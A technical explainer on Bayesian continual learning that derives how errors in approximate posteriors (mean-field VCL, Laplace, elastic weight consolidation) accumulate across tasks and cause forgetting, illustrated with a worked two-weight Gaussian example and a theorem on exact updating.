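# Posterior approximation in Bayesian continual learning: how its errors affect forgetting

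## Bayesian updating as a penalty on changing old weights

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks when the data from earlier tasks are gone by the time later ones arrive. The reason may be legal or practical. Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, mention a hospital that does not want to keep patient records indefinitely and a quadcopter that gathers too much data for complete retraining. A neural network that is then trained on a second task in the ordinary way usually loses much of its ability on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

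Some methods for reducing forgetting are Bayesian. They keep a probability distribution over the network's weights as a record of what the old data implied, and use it as the prior for the next task. In practice, the distribution works as a penalty on changing weights that the old tasks depend on.

### Why continued training erases an old task

The Split MNIST benchmark divides MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Suppose the network has two outputs, one for even digits and one for odd. After training on the first pair, its weights are at a point $\theta_A$ where the loss on 0s and 1s is low. When training moves on to 2s and 3s, each gradient step shifts the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the current images. The 0s and 1s no longer contribute to the gradient, so nothing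 prevents a step from worsening the network's answers on them, and because both pairs share the same weights, many steps will. Joint training avoids this by mixing data from all tasks throughout, so the old images still contribute to the gradient.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that a large network has so many weight settings with equal performance that a good solution to the second task probably lies close to the first-task weights $\theta_A$. To keep the network near $\theta_A$, they tried penalizing every weight equally for moving away from its old value. They tested this on permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. The network forgot the first task much less severely, but it could not learn the second properly because the penalty also restricted weights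 that the first task hardly used. A useful penalty therefore has to be stronger for the weights that matter more to the first task.

To put a number on forgetting, let $A_{i,j}$ stand for test accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the usual measure, backward transfer over $m$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(A_{m,j}-A_{j,j}\right).$$

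A value of −0.10 means that accuracy on the earlier tasks has dropped by an average of ten percentage points since the network first learned them. A network that never changed its weights would score zero, so researchers also report average accuracy over all tasks.

The difficulty of continual learning depends heavily on what the network must infer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the network receives a task label. In domain-incremental learning, it gets no label, but every task has the same set of possible answers. In class-incremental learning, it gets no label and must choose among all the classes seen so far, including classes that never appeared in the same task. The first scenario allows a multi-head network, which has a separate output layer for each task and uses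 the label to pick one. The other two normally require a single-head network, which has one output layer shared by all tasks.

| Scenario | Question on Split MNIST | Output layer | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of this named pair? | Multi-head | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of its pair? | Single-head, two outputs | 60.1% | 98.6% |
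| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | Single-head, ten outputs | 19.9% | 98.2% |

These are final accuracies averaged over the five tasks, for a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. The 19.9% is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits.

### The posterior as a record of old data

Write $\theta$ for the vector of all the weights, $p(\theta)$ for the prior (the distribution over weights before any data) and $D_t$ for the data of task $t$. The posterior $p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})$ is the distribution over weights given the first $t$ datasets. Bayes' rule gives

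$$p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^{t}p(D_s\mid\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid D_{1:t-1})\,p(D_t\mid\theta).$$

So the posterior after $t$ tasks is the posterior after $t-1$ tasks times the likelihood of the new data, rescaled to integrate to one. In the last expression the old datasets appear only inside the old posterior. For two tasks, taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

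$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)=-\log p(D_2\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid D_1)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on the second task. The second term, which depends only on the weights, is the penalty. By Bayes' rule, it consists of the loss on the first task plus a fixed term from the prior. If the posterior is exact, training on the second task with this penalty is therefore the same optimisation problem as training on both tasks jointly.

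The derivation assumes that one $\theta$ governs every task and that the datasets are independent given $\theta$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the second assumption is weaker than plain independence. While the weights are unknown, data from one task still affect what to expect from the next. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) notes that, under the first assumption, success depends on there being a compromise setting of the shared weights that works across the tasks. Even exact inference cannot help if no such setting exists.

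Whether multi-head networks fit the recursion is debatable. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) argues that task-incremental learning does not, because the recursion needs no task label to make predictions. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats every head as part of $\theta$ and leaves the heads of future tasks at their prior until the data arrive. Under that treatment the recursion is valid, with the task label as another input. The objection is probably best taken as a warning about evidence, because when a label picks the right head, some of the retention comes from the label, and an experimenter can easily credit it to the posterior.

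Since the likelihoods simply multiply, the final posterior is the same whatever order the tasks come in, a point that *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also makes. Kessler and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Let each observation $y_i$ equal an unknown number $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, and let the prior be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior is then always a Gaussian, and each new observation updates its mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ by

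$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}+\frac{1}{s^2},\qquad \mu_t=\sigma_t^2\left(\frac{y_t}{s^2}+\frac{\mu_{t-1}}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}\right)=\sigma_t^2\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{y_i}{s^2}.$$

The posterior mean is a scaled sum over all the observations, so their order does not affect it. Two stored numbers replace the entire dataset without loss. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that, under stated assumptions, exact Bayesian updates do not forget for a much wider class of learners.

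### Projection and the variational penalty

Neural networks offer no such shortcut. The likelihood is a complicated function of the weights, and the posterior has no compact summary like a mean and a variance. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the standard way round this as two alternating steps. The update step multiplies the stored distribution by the new likelihood. The projection step replaces the intractable product with the closest member of some family that a computer can handle, usually the Gaussians:

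$$q_t(\theta)=\mathrm{proj}\big(q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(D_t\mid\theta)\big),\qquad q_0(\theta)=p(\theta).$$

The stored distribution $q_t$ is the approximate posterior. The projection error is the difference in log density between the normalised product and its replacement. At task $t$, $q_{t-1}$ enters the bracket with whatever errors it already has, because the true posterior is no longer available. Nguyen and colleagues list four possible projections: Laplace's approximation, KL divergence minimisation, moment matching and importance sampling. Most of the work on neural networks builds on the first two.

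Variational continual learning (VCL), the method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced, uses the KL divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ this is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta)]$. It is zero only when the two agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. VCL picks the $q_t$ with the smallest divergence from the normalised product. Writing out the logarithm of the product splits that divergence into two parts and a constant, so that minimising it is the same as maximising

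$$\mathcal{L}_t(q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

The first term favors weight distributions that explain the new data, and the second penalizes moving away from the old distribution. In theory, the penalty needs no tuned multiplier.

VCL normally uses a mean-field Gaussian, which treats every weight as independent of the others and stores a mean and a variance for each. The KL term is then a sum over weights. For a single weight with old mean $\mu_{t-1}$ and old variance $\sigma_{t-1}^2$ it comes to

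$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})=\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^2}{2\sigma_{t-1}^2}+\frac12\left[\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}\right].$$

The first part is a quadratic penalty on moving the mean away from its old value, divided by the old variance. If the old data left a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01, moving its mean by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 50 units of log-likelihood. With a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for the same move is 0.005. Enough new data can outweigh even the larger penalty. A Split MNIST task has about 12,000 training images, so an average gain of just over 0.004 per image would offset it. *Uncertainty-based Continual Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Ahn, Cha and colleagues, 2019) interprets the inverse variance as a separate penalty strength for each weight. It also notes that the bracketed part is smallest when the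 new variance equals the old one, so a weight that mattered for earlier tasks tends to stay marked as important.

For a Gaussian over all the weights together, the inverse variance becomes the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. As Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, show, the pull on the means depends on the vector of their changes, $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}$, and equals

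$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}\,\delta.$$

The diagonal entries of the precision matrix determine the penalty for changing one weight alone, and the off-diagonal entries determine how changes to different weights jointly affect it. If an old task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount should carry no penalty. This requires off-diagonal entries to cancel the diagonal terms. A mean-field approximation sets the off-diagonal entries to zero, so it penalizes the change.

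### The Laplace penalty and elastic weight consolidation

The Laplace approximation gets to a similar penalty by a cheaper route. Train the network on the first task until it reaches a minimum of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_1)$, and call the weights there $\mu_1$. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves a constant and a quadratic term, and a quadratic log density is a Gaussian. Its mean is $\mu_1$, and its precision matrix $\Lambda_1$ is the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point. Training on task $t+1$ then means minimising

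$$-\log p(D_{t+1}\mid\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_t)^{\top}\Lambda_t(\theta-\mu_t).$$

The minimum becomes the new mean $\mu_{t+1}$, and the precision matrix grows by the curvature of the new task's loss:

$$\Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+H_{t+1}(\mu_{t+1}).$$

Here $H_{t+1}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(D_{t+1}\mid\theta)$, and the recursion starts from the precision of the prior. Huszár describes the penalty as a locally correct quadratic proxy for the old task's loss. Training with it should resemble joint training close to $\mu_t$, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this further away.

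A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million million entries, which takes terabytes to store. Two simplifications make the method usable. One replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, the expected outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines its $i$-th diagonal entry as

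$$F_{i}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the weights after the old task, the inputs come from the old data and the labels come from the network's own predictions. If nudging a weight barely changes those predictions, its entry is small and the weight is free to move. The Fisher information needs only first derivatives and can never give a negative curvature. Near a good minimum it approximates the average Hessian per example. The other simplification keeps only the diagonal.

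Together they give elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. For a second task B after a first task A, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

with $\theta^*_A$ the weights after task A. They compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with a stiffness that depends on how much task A needs the weight. The effect is easy to see on small problems. In the task-incremental runs of van de Ven, EWC raised final accuracy on Split MNIST from 85.4% to 99.1%, and on Split CIFAR-10, a similar sequence built from small colour photographs, from 69.5% to 84.9%. Ritter and colleagues drop the diagonal restriction in part, with a Kronecker-factored matrix that keeps interactions between weights in the same layer.

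Bayes' rule fixes the value of the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty. If the new loss and the Fisher information are both averages over examples, $\lambda$ should be the ratio of the old task's size to the new one's, which is 1 for tasks of equal size. In practice researchers tune $\lambda$, and Loo and colleagues report that methods like EWC typically work best with values between 10 and 1,000. Ritter and colleagues interpret a value far from 1 as a sign that the approximation has misjudged the uncertainty in the weights.

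For three or more tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights near the solutions of all earlier tasks, with a separate penalty for each if necessary. Huszár showed that the recursion gives a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, with the Fisher terms of all earlier tasks added together. The penalty used while training on task B already pulls the weights toward those learned on task A, so a second penalty anchored at task A's weights counts task A's data twice and favours the earliest tasks. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can hide this bias. The corrected version is called online EWC.

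VCL and online EWC are closely related despite their different derivations. Both add each new task's curvature to a running total, but VCL averages the curvature over $q_t$, whereas EWC measures it at one point. Loo and colleagues multiplied VCL's KL term by a factor $\beta$, a form of tempering (changing the relative weight of likelihood and prior), and showed that the method becomes online EWC with $\lambda=1$ as $\beta$ goes to zero.

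### What the penalty rests on

All of these methods regularise the weights. An alternative is to regularise the network's outputs, which lets the weights change freely as long as the predictions on chosen inputs stay close to their old values.

Farquhar and Gal call methods like VCL and EWC prior-focused, and note that they assume the stored distribution approximates the posterior well enough to serve as the next prior. This assumption is strong because, as *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) observes, such methods rely on the prior term to capture everything learned on previous tasks. They have no way to recover information that the Gaussian leaves out. When Nguyen and colleagues proposed VCL, they worried that repeated approximations might accumulate errors until the network forgot old tasks, so they added a coreset, a small store of old examples.

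The penalty therefore protects old tasks only as well as the stored distribution describes them. How much would these methods still forget if that description were exact?

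## How an error in one posterior becomes forgetting in the next task

Some forgetting might remain even with an exact posterior, since Kessler and colleagues still observed it with near-exact inference. Approximating the posterior adds more. A few lines of algebra show that all of the error in one posterior carries over to the next.

### The error recursion

Let $p_t(\theta)$ stand for the true posterior $p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})$, and define the error after task $t$ as a difference in log density:

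$$e_t(\theta)=\log q_t(\theta)-\log p_t(\theta).$$

This is a function of the weights, not a single number. It is positive where the stored density is too high and negative where it is too low. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the projection error at task $t$. The stored distribution and the true posterior then change as follows, where $\tilde Z_t$ and $Z_t$ are the constants that make each one integrate to one:

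$$\log q_t=\log q_{t-1}+\log p(D_t\mid\theta)-\log\tilde Z_t+r_t,$$
$$\log p_t=\log p_{t-1}+\log p(D_t\mid\theta)-\log Z_t.$$

The likelihood of the new data is the same in both lines, so subtraction removes it:

$$e_t=e_{t-1}+r_t+\text{constant}.$$

Both sequences start from the same prior, so $e_0=0$ and $e_t$ is the sum of all the projection errors so far, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights and has no effect on training. Nothing in the recursion shrinks an old error. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) also point out in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* that in VCL, one especially poor estimate carries its error over to the next step in full.

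To see what the error does to training, write out the loss for task $t+1$:

$$-\log p(D_{t+1}\mid\theta)-\log q_t(\theta)=\underbrace{-\log p(D_{t+1}\mid\theta)-\log p_t(\theta)}_{\text{joint training loss}}-\,e_t(\theta).$$

So the network minimises the joint loss minus the accumulated error. Where $e_t$ is positive, the penalty is too weak and the weights can move there at the old tasks' expense. Where it is negative, the penalty is too strong and may keep the network away from a solution that suits every task. At the joint solution $\theta^*$ the joint loss has zero gradient, so the only remaining force is the slope of the error. If all the losses are quadratic, training ends at a point $\hat\theta$ given by

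$$\hat\theta-\theta^*=A^{-1}\,\nabla e_t(\theta^*),$$

where $A$ is the Hessian of the loss that training actually minimises. A uniform error does no harm. What matters is how the error changes from one weight setting to another.

The projection error $r_t$ can also be read as the log error in an approximate likelihood. Minka (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyses assumed-density filtering, which processes observations one at a time and projects the posterior after each. Minka shows that this projection is equivalent to replacing the new likelihood with an approximate term proportional to $q_t/q_{t-1}$ and then updating exactly. A network training on its tenth task therefore uses the actual likelihood for that task and approximate terms for the previous nine.

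Minka also notes that a single pass may discard information early that turns out to matter later, and that its result depends on the order of the data. This is because each projection starts from the current $q_{t-1}$. Errors accumulate, and an early error also changes the distributions that later steps project, which changes the errors those steps introduce.

The summed error may grow or shrink. If the errors have the same direction at every task, their sum grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If they are independent and average zero, it grows only with the square root of that number, and errors of opposite sign cancel. The prospects are fairly good on a steady stream of similar data. *Fast Approximate Bayesian Contextual Cold Start Learning (FAB-COST)* (2020) cites a 1998 result by Opper that the precision matrix of assumed-density filtering approaches the Fisher information as observations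 accumulate. This result gives little reassurance when the tasks differ by design. *Continual Multi-task Gaussian Processes* (2019) describes error accumulation as the usual result of using approximate posteriors as priors. Its method reconstructs the prior at each step to avoid passing the error on, and is meant to keep predictions stable over as many as 1,000 updates. Melo and colleagues instead spread the penalty over several past posteriors.

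### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

It is natural to hope that a small KL divergence means little forgetting. But the divergence from the true posterior is only an average of the error, taken over the stored distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[e_t(\theta)\big].$$

He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, work out what happens at the next task and call the problem the variational gap. The correct penalty for task $t+1$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t)$. VCL has no access to $p_t$ and uses $\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1}\,\|\,q_t)$. The two differ by

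$$\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t)-\mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1}\,\|\,q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_{t+1}}\big[e_t(\theta)\big].$$

This is the same error function, averaged over a different distribution. Fitting $q_t$ controls the error where $q_t$ has its mass, but the next task moves that mass to a region that depends on data that weren't available when $q_t$ was fitted. He and Lin conclude that the gap can be arbitrarily large, no matter how small the divergence was.

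Suppose the true posterior over a single weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the stored Gaussian has the right mean but a precision 10% too high. The divergence between the two is about 0.002. If the next task moves the weight ten standard deviations from the mean, the stored penalty is 55 units of log-likelihood, while the correct one is 50. The error was negligible at the time of fitting but is now 5 units, and it grows with the square of the distance.

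He and Lin give a sufficient condition for safety:

$$\max_\theta\left|\log\frac{q_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta)}\right|<\varepsilon.$$

If the log ratio is below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, its average is also below $\varepsilon$, whatever the next task is. Finding such a $q_t$ has been described as a hard minimax problem. Two Gaussians with different precision matrices fail this condition for every $\varepsilon$, because their log ratio is an unbounded quadratic function. A bound over the region that training will visit would be enough, but that region depends on the future tasks.

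An approximation with a small divergence can even get the mean or variance of the current posterior wrong. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) construct pairs of single-peaked distributions with a divergence below 0.9 whose means differ by any chosen number of posterior standard deviations. They also approximate a heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian, keeping the divergence below 0.12 while the true variance exceeds the Gaussian's by any chosen factor. They note that divergences in practice easily range from 1 to nearly 500, so both values are small.

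*Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) shows that, in its setting, a sufficiently small divergence does bound the errors in the predicted mean and variance. This guarantee covers predictions from the current posterior, but continual learning also requires the density to be accurate where that posterior has almost no mass.

He and Lin also measured the gap by training a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, on MNIST one digit at a time. They defined forgetting as the increase in the number of bits needed to encode the old images. A joint Bayesian version, with access to all the images so far, forgot almost nothing. VCL forgot less than training without protection but more than a method that replays generated images. He and Lin attribute the whole difference between VCL and the joint version to the use of $q_t$ in place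 of $p_t$. The two objectives do differ only in this way, but the two runs also optimise on different data, so part of the measured difference may come from the optimisation.

### Two weights and two observations

A model with two weights and Gaussian noise lets us calculate every step exactly. The prior is $N(0,I)$. Task 1 provides the observation $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ and task 2 provides $\theta_1=3$, each with precision 100 (a noise standard deviation of 0.1). The tasks don't conflict, since $\theta_1=3$ and $\theta_2=-1$ satisfy both.

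After task 1, the precision matrix and the mean are

$$\Lambda_1=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda_1\mu_1=\begin{pmatrix}200\\200\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.995\\0.995\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model predicts 1.99 for task 1. The posterior's precision is 201 in the direction where both weights rise together, but only 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so it tightly constrains the sum of the weights and barely constrains their difference.

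Exact updating for task 2 adds 100 to the top-left entry of the matrix and 300 to the first entry of the right-hand side:

$$\begin{pmatrix}201&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}\mu_2=\begin{pmatrix}500\\200\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu_2=\begin{pmatrix}2.961\\-0.951\end{pmatrix}.$$

The predictions are now 2.01 for task 1 and 2.96 for task 2. Task 2 contains no information about $\theta_2$, but the off-diagonal entries lower $\theta_2$ as $\theta_1$ rises, which keeps the sum near 2.

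Now store a mean-field Gaussian after task 1. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) contains a short proof that the diagonal Gaussian closest in VCL's divergence keeps the exact mean and takes its precisions from the diagonal of the precision matrix. Both weights get a precision of 101. (A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature stores the same thing.) Task 2 then changes $\theta_1$ alone:

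$$\theta_1=\frac{101\times0.995+100\times3}{101+100}=1.993,\qquad\theta_2=0.995.$$

The predictions are 2.99 and 1.99. Both are wrong by about 1, or ten times the noise, so the model has forgotten task 1 and failed to learn task 2.

The error function explains why. With $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes from the task 1 means, it is

$$e_1=1.96+100\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

Under the stored Gaussian, each change has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the second term is typically around 1 in size and averages zero. The KL divergence is 1.96. At the exact two-task solution, the changes are 1.97 and −1.95, and the error is −381. The correct penalty for these changes is 3.8, but the stored posterior gives 386. The damage depends on where the next task pushes the weights. If task 2 had observed $\theta_1=1$ instead of 3, the same mean-field posterior would have led to predictions of 1.99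 and 1.00, which match the exact ones to two decimals.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that choosing a diagonal approximation involves a trade-off. If the weights are correlated in the true posterior, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three things: the variance of each weight, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. VCL's divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, while the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, matches the variances. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) lists a diagonal filter based on each divergence among methods for training networks on streaming data.

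| Stored after task 1 | Precision of each weight | Final weights | Prediction for task 1 (observed 2) | Prediction for task 2 (observed 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 101, with off-diagonal 100 | (2.961, −0.951) | 2.01 | 2.96 |
| Diagonal, correct precisions | 101 | (1.993, 0.995) | 2.99 | 1.99 |
| Diagonal, correct overall spread | 14.2 | (2.751, 0.995) | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Diagonal, correct variances | 1.99 | (2.961, 0.995) | 3.96 | 2.96 |

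With the correct variances, the model learns task 2 as well as exact updating does but forgets task 1 completely. Its penalty for moving $\theta_1$ that far while $\theta_2$ stays fixed is 3.8 units, when the correct penalty is 195. The true variance of $\theta_1$ is large only because $\theta_2$ can compensate for changes in $\theta_1$, and a diagonal Gaussian cannot represent that dependence.

Tuning the penalty strength can't fix this. Task 2's loss doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, and a diagonal penalty is lowest when $\theta_2$ stays where it was, so $\theta_2$ remains at 0.995 for any strength. Changing the strength only moves $\theta_1$ between 0.995 and 3. The task 1 prediction is then too high by $\theta_1-1.005$ and the task 2 prediction too low by $3-\theta_1$, so the errors always add up to 1.995. They are equal, at about 1.0 each, when the penalty's precision is 99, which is almost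 exactly the precision that mean-field inference gives. A stronger penalty reduces the task 1 error but increases the task 2 error by the same amount.

The diagonal Gaussian family contains a good answer to this problem, but the sequence of projections doesn't lead to it. Fitted to both observations at once, the best diagonal Gaussian has the exact mean, (2.961, −0.951), and makes the right predictions. Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, measures error against this joint fit within the family instead of against the true posterior. For each old dataset, Khan's correction is the true loss minus the stand-in stored for it. In the example the correction is $100\,\delta_1\delta_2$ plus a constant, and adding it to the task 2 objective recovers the joint fit. Computing the correction for a real network requires the old data or a substitute. In linear regression, the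 correction vanishes with a full covariance matrix because the stored Gaussian is exact.

In the same model, errors can cancel or compound. If task 2 observes $\theta_1-\theta_2=0$, it adds −100 to each off-diagonal entry of the true precision matrix, which becomes diagonal with entries of 201. The mean-field posterior is then exact, even though both projections were wrong. If task 2 instead observes the sum again, the missing off-diagonal entries grow from 100 to 200.

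### Four sources of error

The only error in the two-weight model comes from the family of distributions, because the loss is quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere, and the fit is exact. In a neural network, unfinished optimisation, Monte Carlo noise and curvature measured at old weights also cause errors.

Family error is the error that remains even with the best fit the family allows. *Layers Matter* (2026) proves that averaging the diagonal of a curvature matrix loses the information that controls its largest eigenvalue, and hence how steep the steepest direction is. In the example, the true matrix has eigenvalues of 201 and 1, while the diagonal matrix that replaces it has 101 twice. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix avoids that problem but still describes only one peak. In one of Minka's tests, with 20 data points, the true posterior had three peaks, and every method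 that fitted a single Gaussian captured just one. If later data favour one of the missing peaks, the stored distribution penalizes a move there as though the old data had ruled it out. Huszár notes that with finite data the Laplace approximation also tends to underestimate the posterior's entropy, which makes the Gaussian too narrow and the penalty too strong.

Optimisation error arises when training stops before reaching the best member of the family. If a gradient $g$ remains, the Laplace derivation drops a nonzero term $g^{\top}\delta$, and the penalty's centre is off by about $H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the curvature. The curvature estimate also becomes less accurate, because the Fisher information approximates the Hessian only near the optimum, and only under conditions such as a large number of samples (*Train with Perturbation, Infer after Merging*, 2025). In variational methods, unfinished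 training can leave variances too close to their starting values, and a variance twice as large as it should be halves the penalty on that weight.

The expected log-likelihood in VCL has no closed form, so the algorithm estimates it from random draws of the weights, which adds Monte Carlo noise. Nguyen and colleagues warned that this could lose additional information at every step. Linearising the network's outputs gives updates without sampling, but replaces the noise with a linearisation error. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* presents these sampling-free updates as a way to avoid the high variance of stochastic variational inference.

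Elastic weight consolidation also has sampling noise when it estimates the Fisher information from few examples. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, argues that noise then dominates the estimate and that variation within each person's recordings makes the estimate worse. Some of these errors are hard to undo, because the next task can overwrite a weight whose estimated precision is close to zero. This can happen to a weight that matters only for rare inputs if the sample contains none of them.

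The remaining source is curvature measured at old weights. The Laplace recursion computes each task's Hessian at the weights where training on that task ended. A Laplace approximation to the joint posterior would compute every Hessian at the latest weights. *Inverse-Hessian Regularization for Continual Learning in ASR* (2026) explains that this is impossible once the old data are gone. Variational methods do not recompute the old curvature either, although they average it over $q_t$, which covers a wider area than a single point. Khan describes the stored terms as stale.

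For a Laplace approximation with a full Hessian, fitted at an exact minimum, $r_t$ is the part of the log-likelihood that a second-order Taylor expansion omits. If the third derivatives are bounded, its size is at most proportional to the cube of the distance from $\mu_t$. An error fixed at task 1 can therefore cause more forgetting at task 10 than at task 2, because the weights have moved further away. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) treats the validity of this expansion as a central assumption, and says that most methods with a Gaussian posterior assume something similar. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested the expansion by using it to predict forgetting. The predictions were generally more accurate at low learning rates, which keep the updates small, and the approximation became inaccurate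 outside a ball around the old optimum. The test covered only small networks because the Hessian takes a lot of computation.

A single training example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct answer. The loss then has a curvature of 0.0099 with respect to the network's output score (the log-odds). If later training lowers that probability to 0.01, the score moves by 9.2 and the loss on this example rises by 4.6, but a quadratic penalty with the old curvature rises by only 0.42.

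Common implementations of elastic weight consolidation do even worse because they use the empirical Fisher, which takes the gradient for the observed label instead of averaging over the labels that the network predicts. For the same example, the empirical Fisher is $0.01^2=0.0001$, and the penalty is 0.004. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) attributes this to the empirical Fisher weighting each example by the squared size of its loss gradient. Examples that the network already fits well therefore add little to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget them.

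## Theorems on exact updating, limited memory and quadratic penalties

None of these errors arises if every update is exact. A theorem in *Forgetting is Everywhere* shows what exact updating guarantees when forgetting is defined in terms of a learner's predictions rather than its accuracy on old tasks.

### What exact updating guarantees

A learner in state $Z$ has a predictive distribution $q(H\mid Z)$ over future observations $H$. Suppose it generates $k$ observations from its own predictions and then trains on them. They contain nothing that the learner had not already encoded, so on average its predictions should stay the same. Let $q_k^*$ be the predictive distribution after those updates, averaged over the generated data. The learner is self-consistent if $q_k^*=q$, and its propensity to forget is the divergence between the two:

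$$\Gamma_k=\mathcal D\big(q\,\|\,q_k^*\big).$$

The theorem states that $\Gamma_k=0$ for exact Bayesian updates. Most of the proof is a cancellation. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the current posterior and $p(y)$ the probability it gives to an observation $y$. Averaging the updated posterior over generated observations gives

$$\int p(y)\,\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(y)}\,dy=\pi(\theta)\int p(y\mid\theta)\,dy=\pi(\theta).$$

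By induction, the same holds for $k$ updates. For example, suppose a coin has unknown bias with a uniform prior. The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after one head and 1/3 after one tail. The two outcomes are equally likely under the prior, so the average prediction after one flip is still 1/2.

The theorem assumes exact Bayesian updates, predictions averaged over the posterior, and some technical conditions. Because the generated data come from the learner itself, the theorem doesn't require a correct model, but it also doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. An exact learner can get worse at task 1 if the data from task 2 conflict with task 1, and a learner that never updates also has $\Gamma_k=0$.

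The main text says that approximate learners "can exhibit forgetting", but an appendix concludes that variational and Laplace methods do forget, because they fail the assumption of exact updates. This doesn't follow, since exact updates are sufficient to avoid forgetting but the paper doesn't prove they are necessary. The paper lists other learners that pass the test, such as a lookup table with unlimited memory, and leaves open whether exact Bayesian updating is the only non-trivial rule that avoids forgetting. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix is exact, so it passes too.

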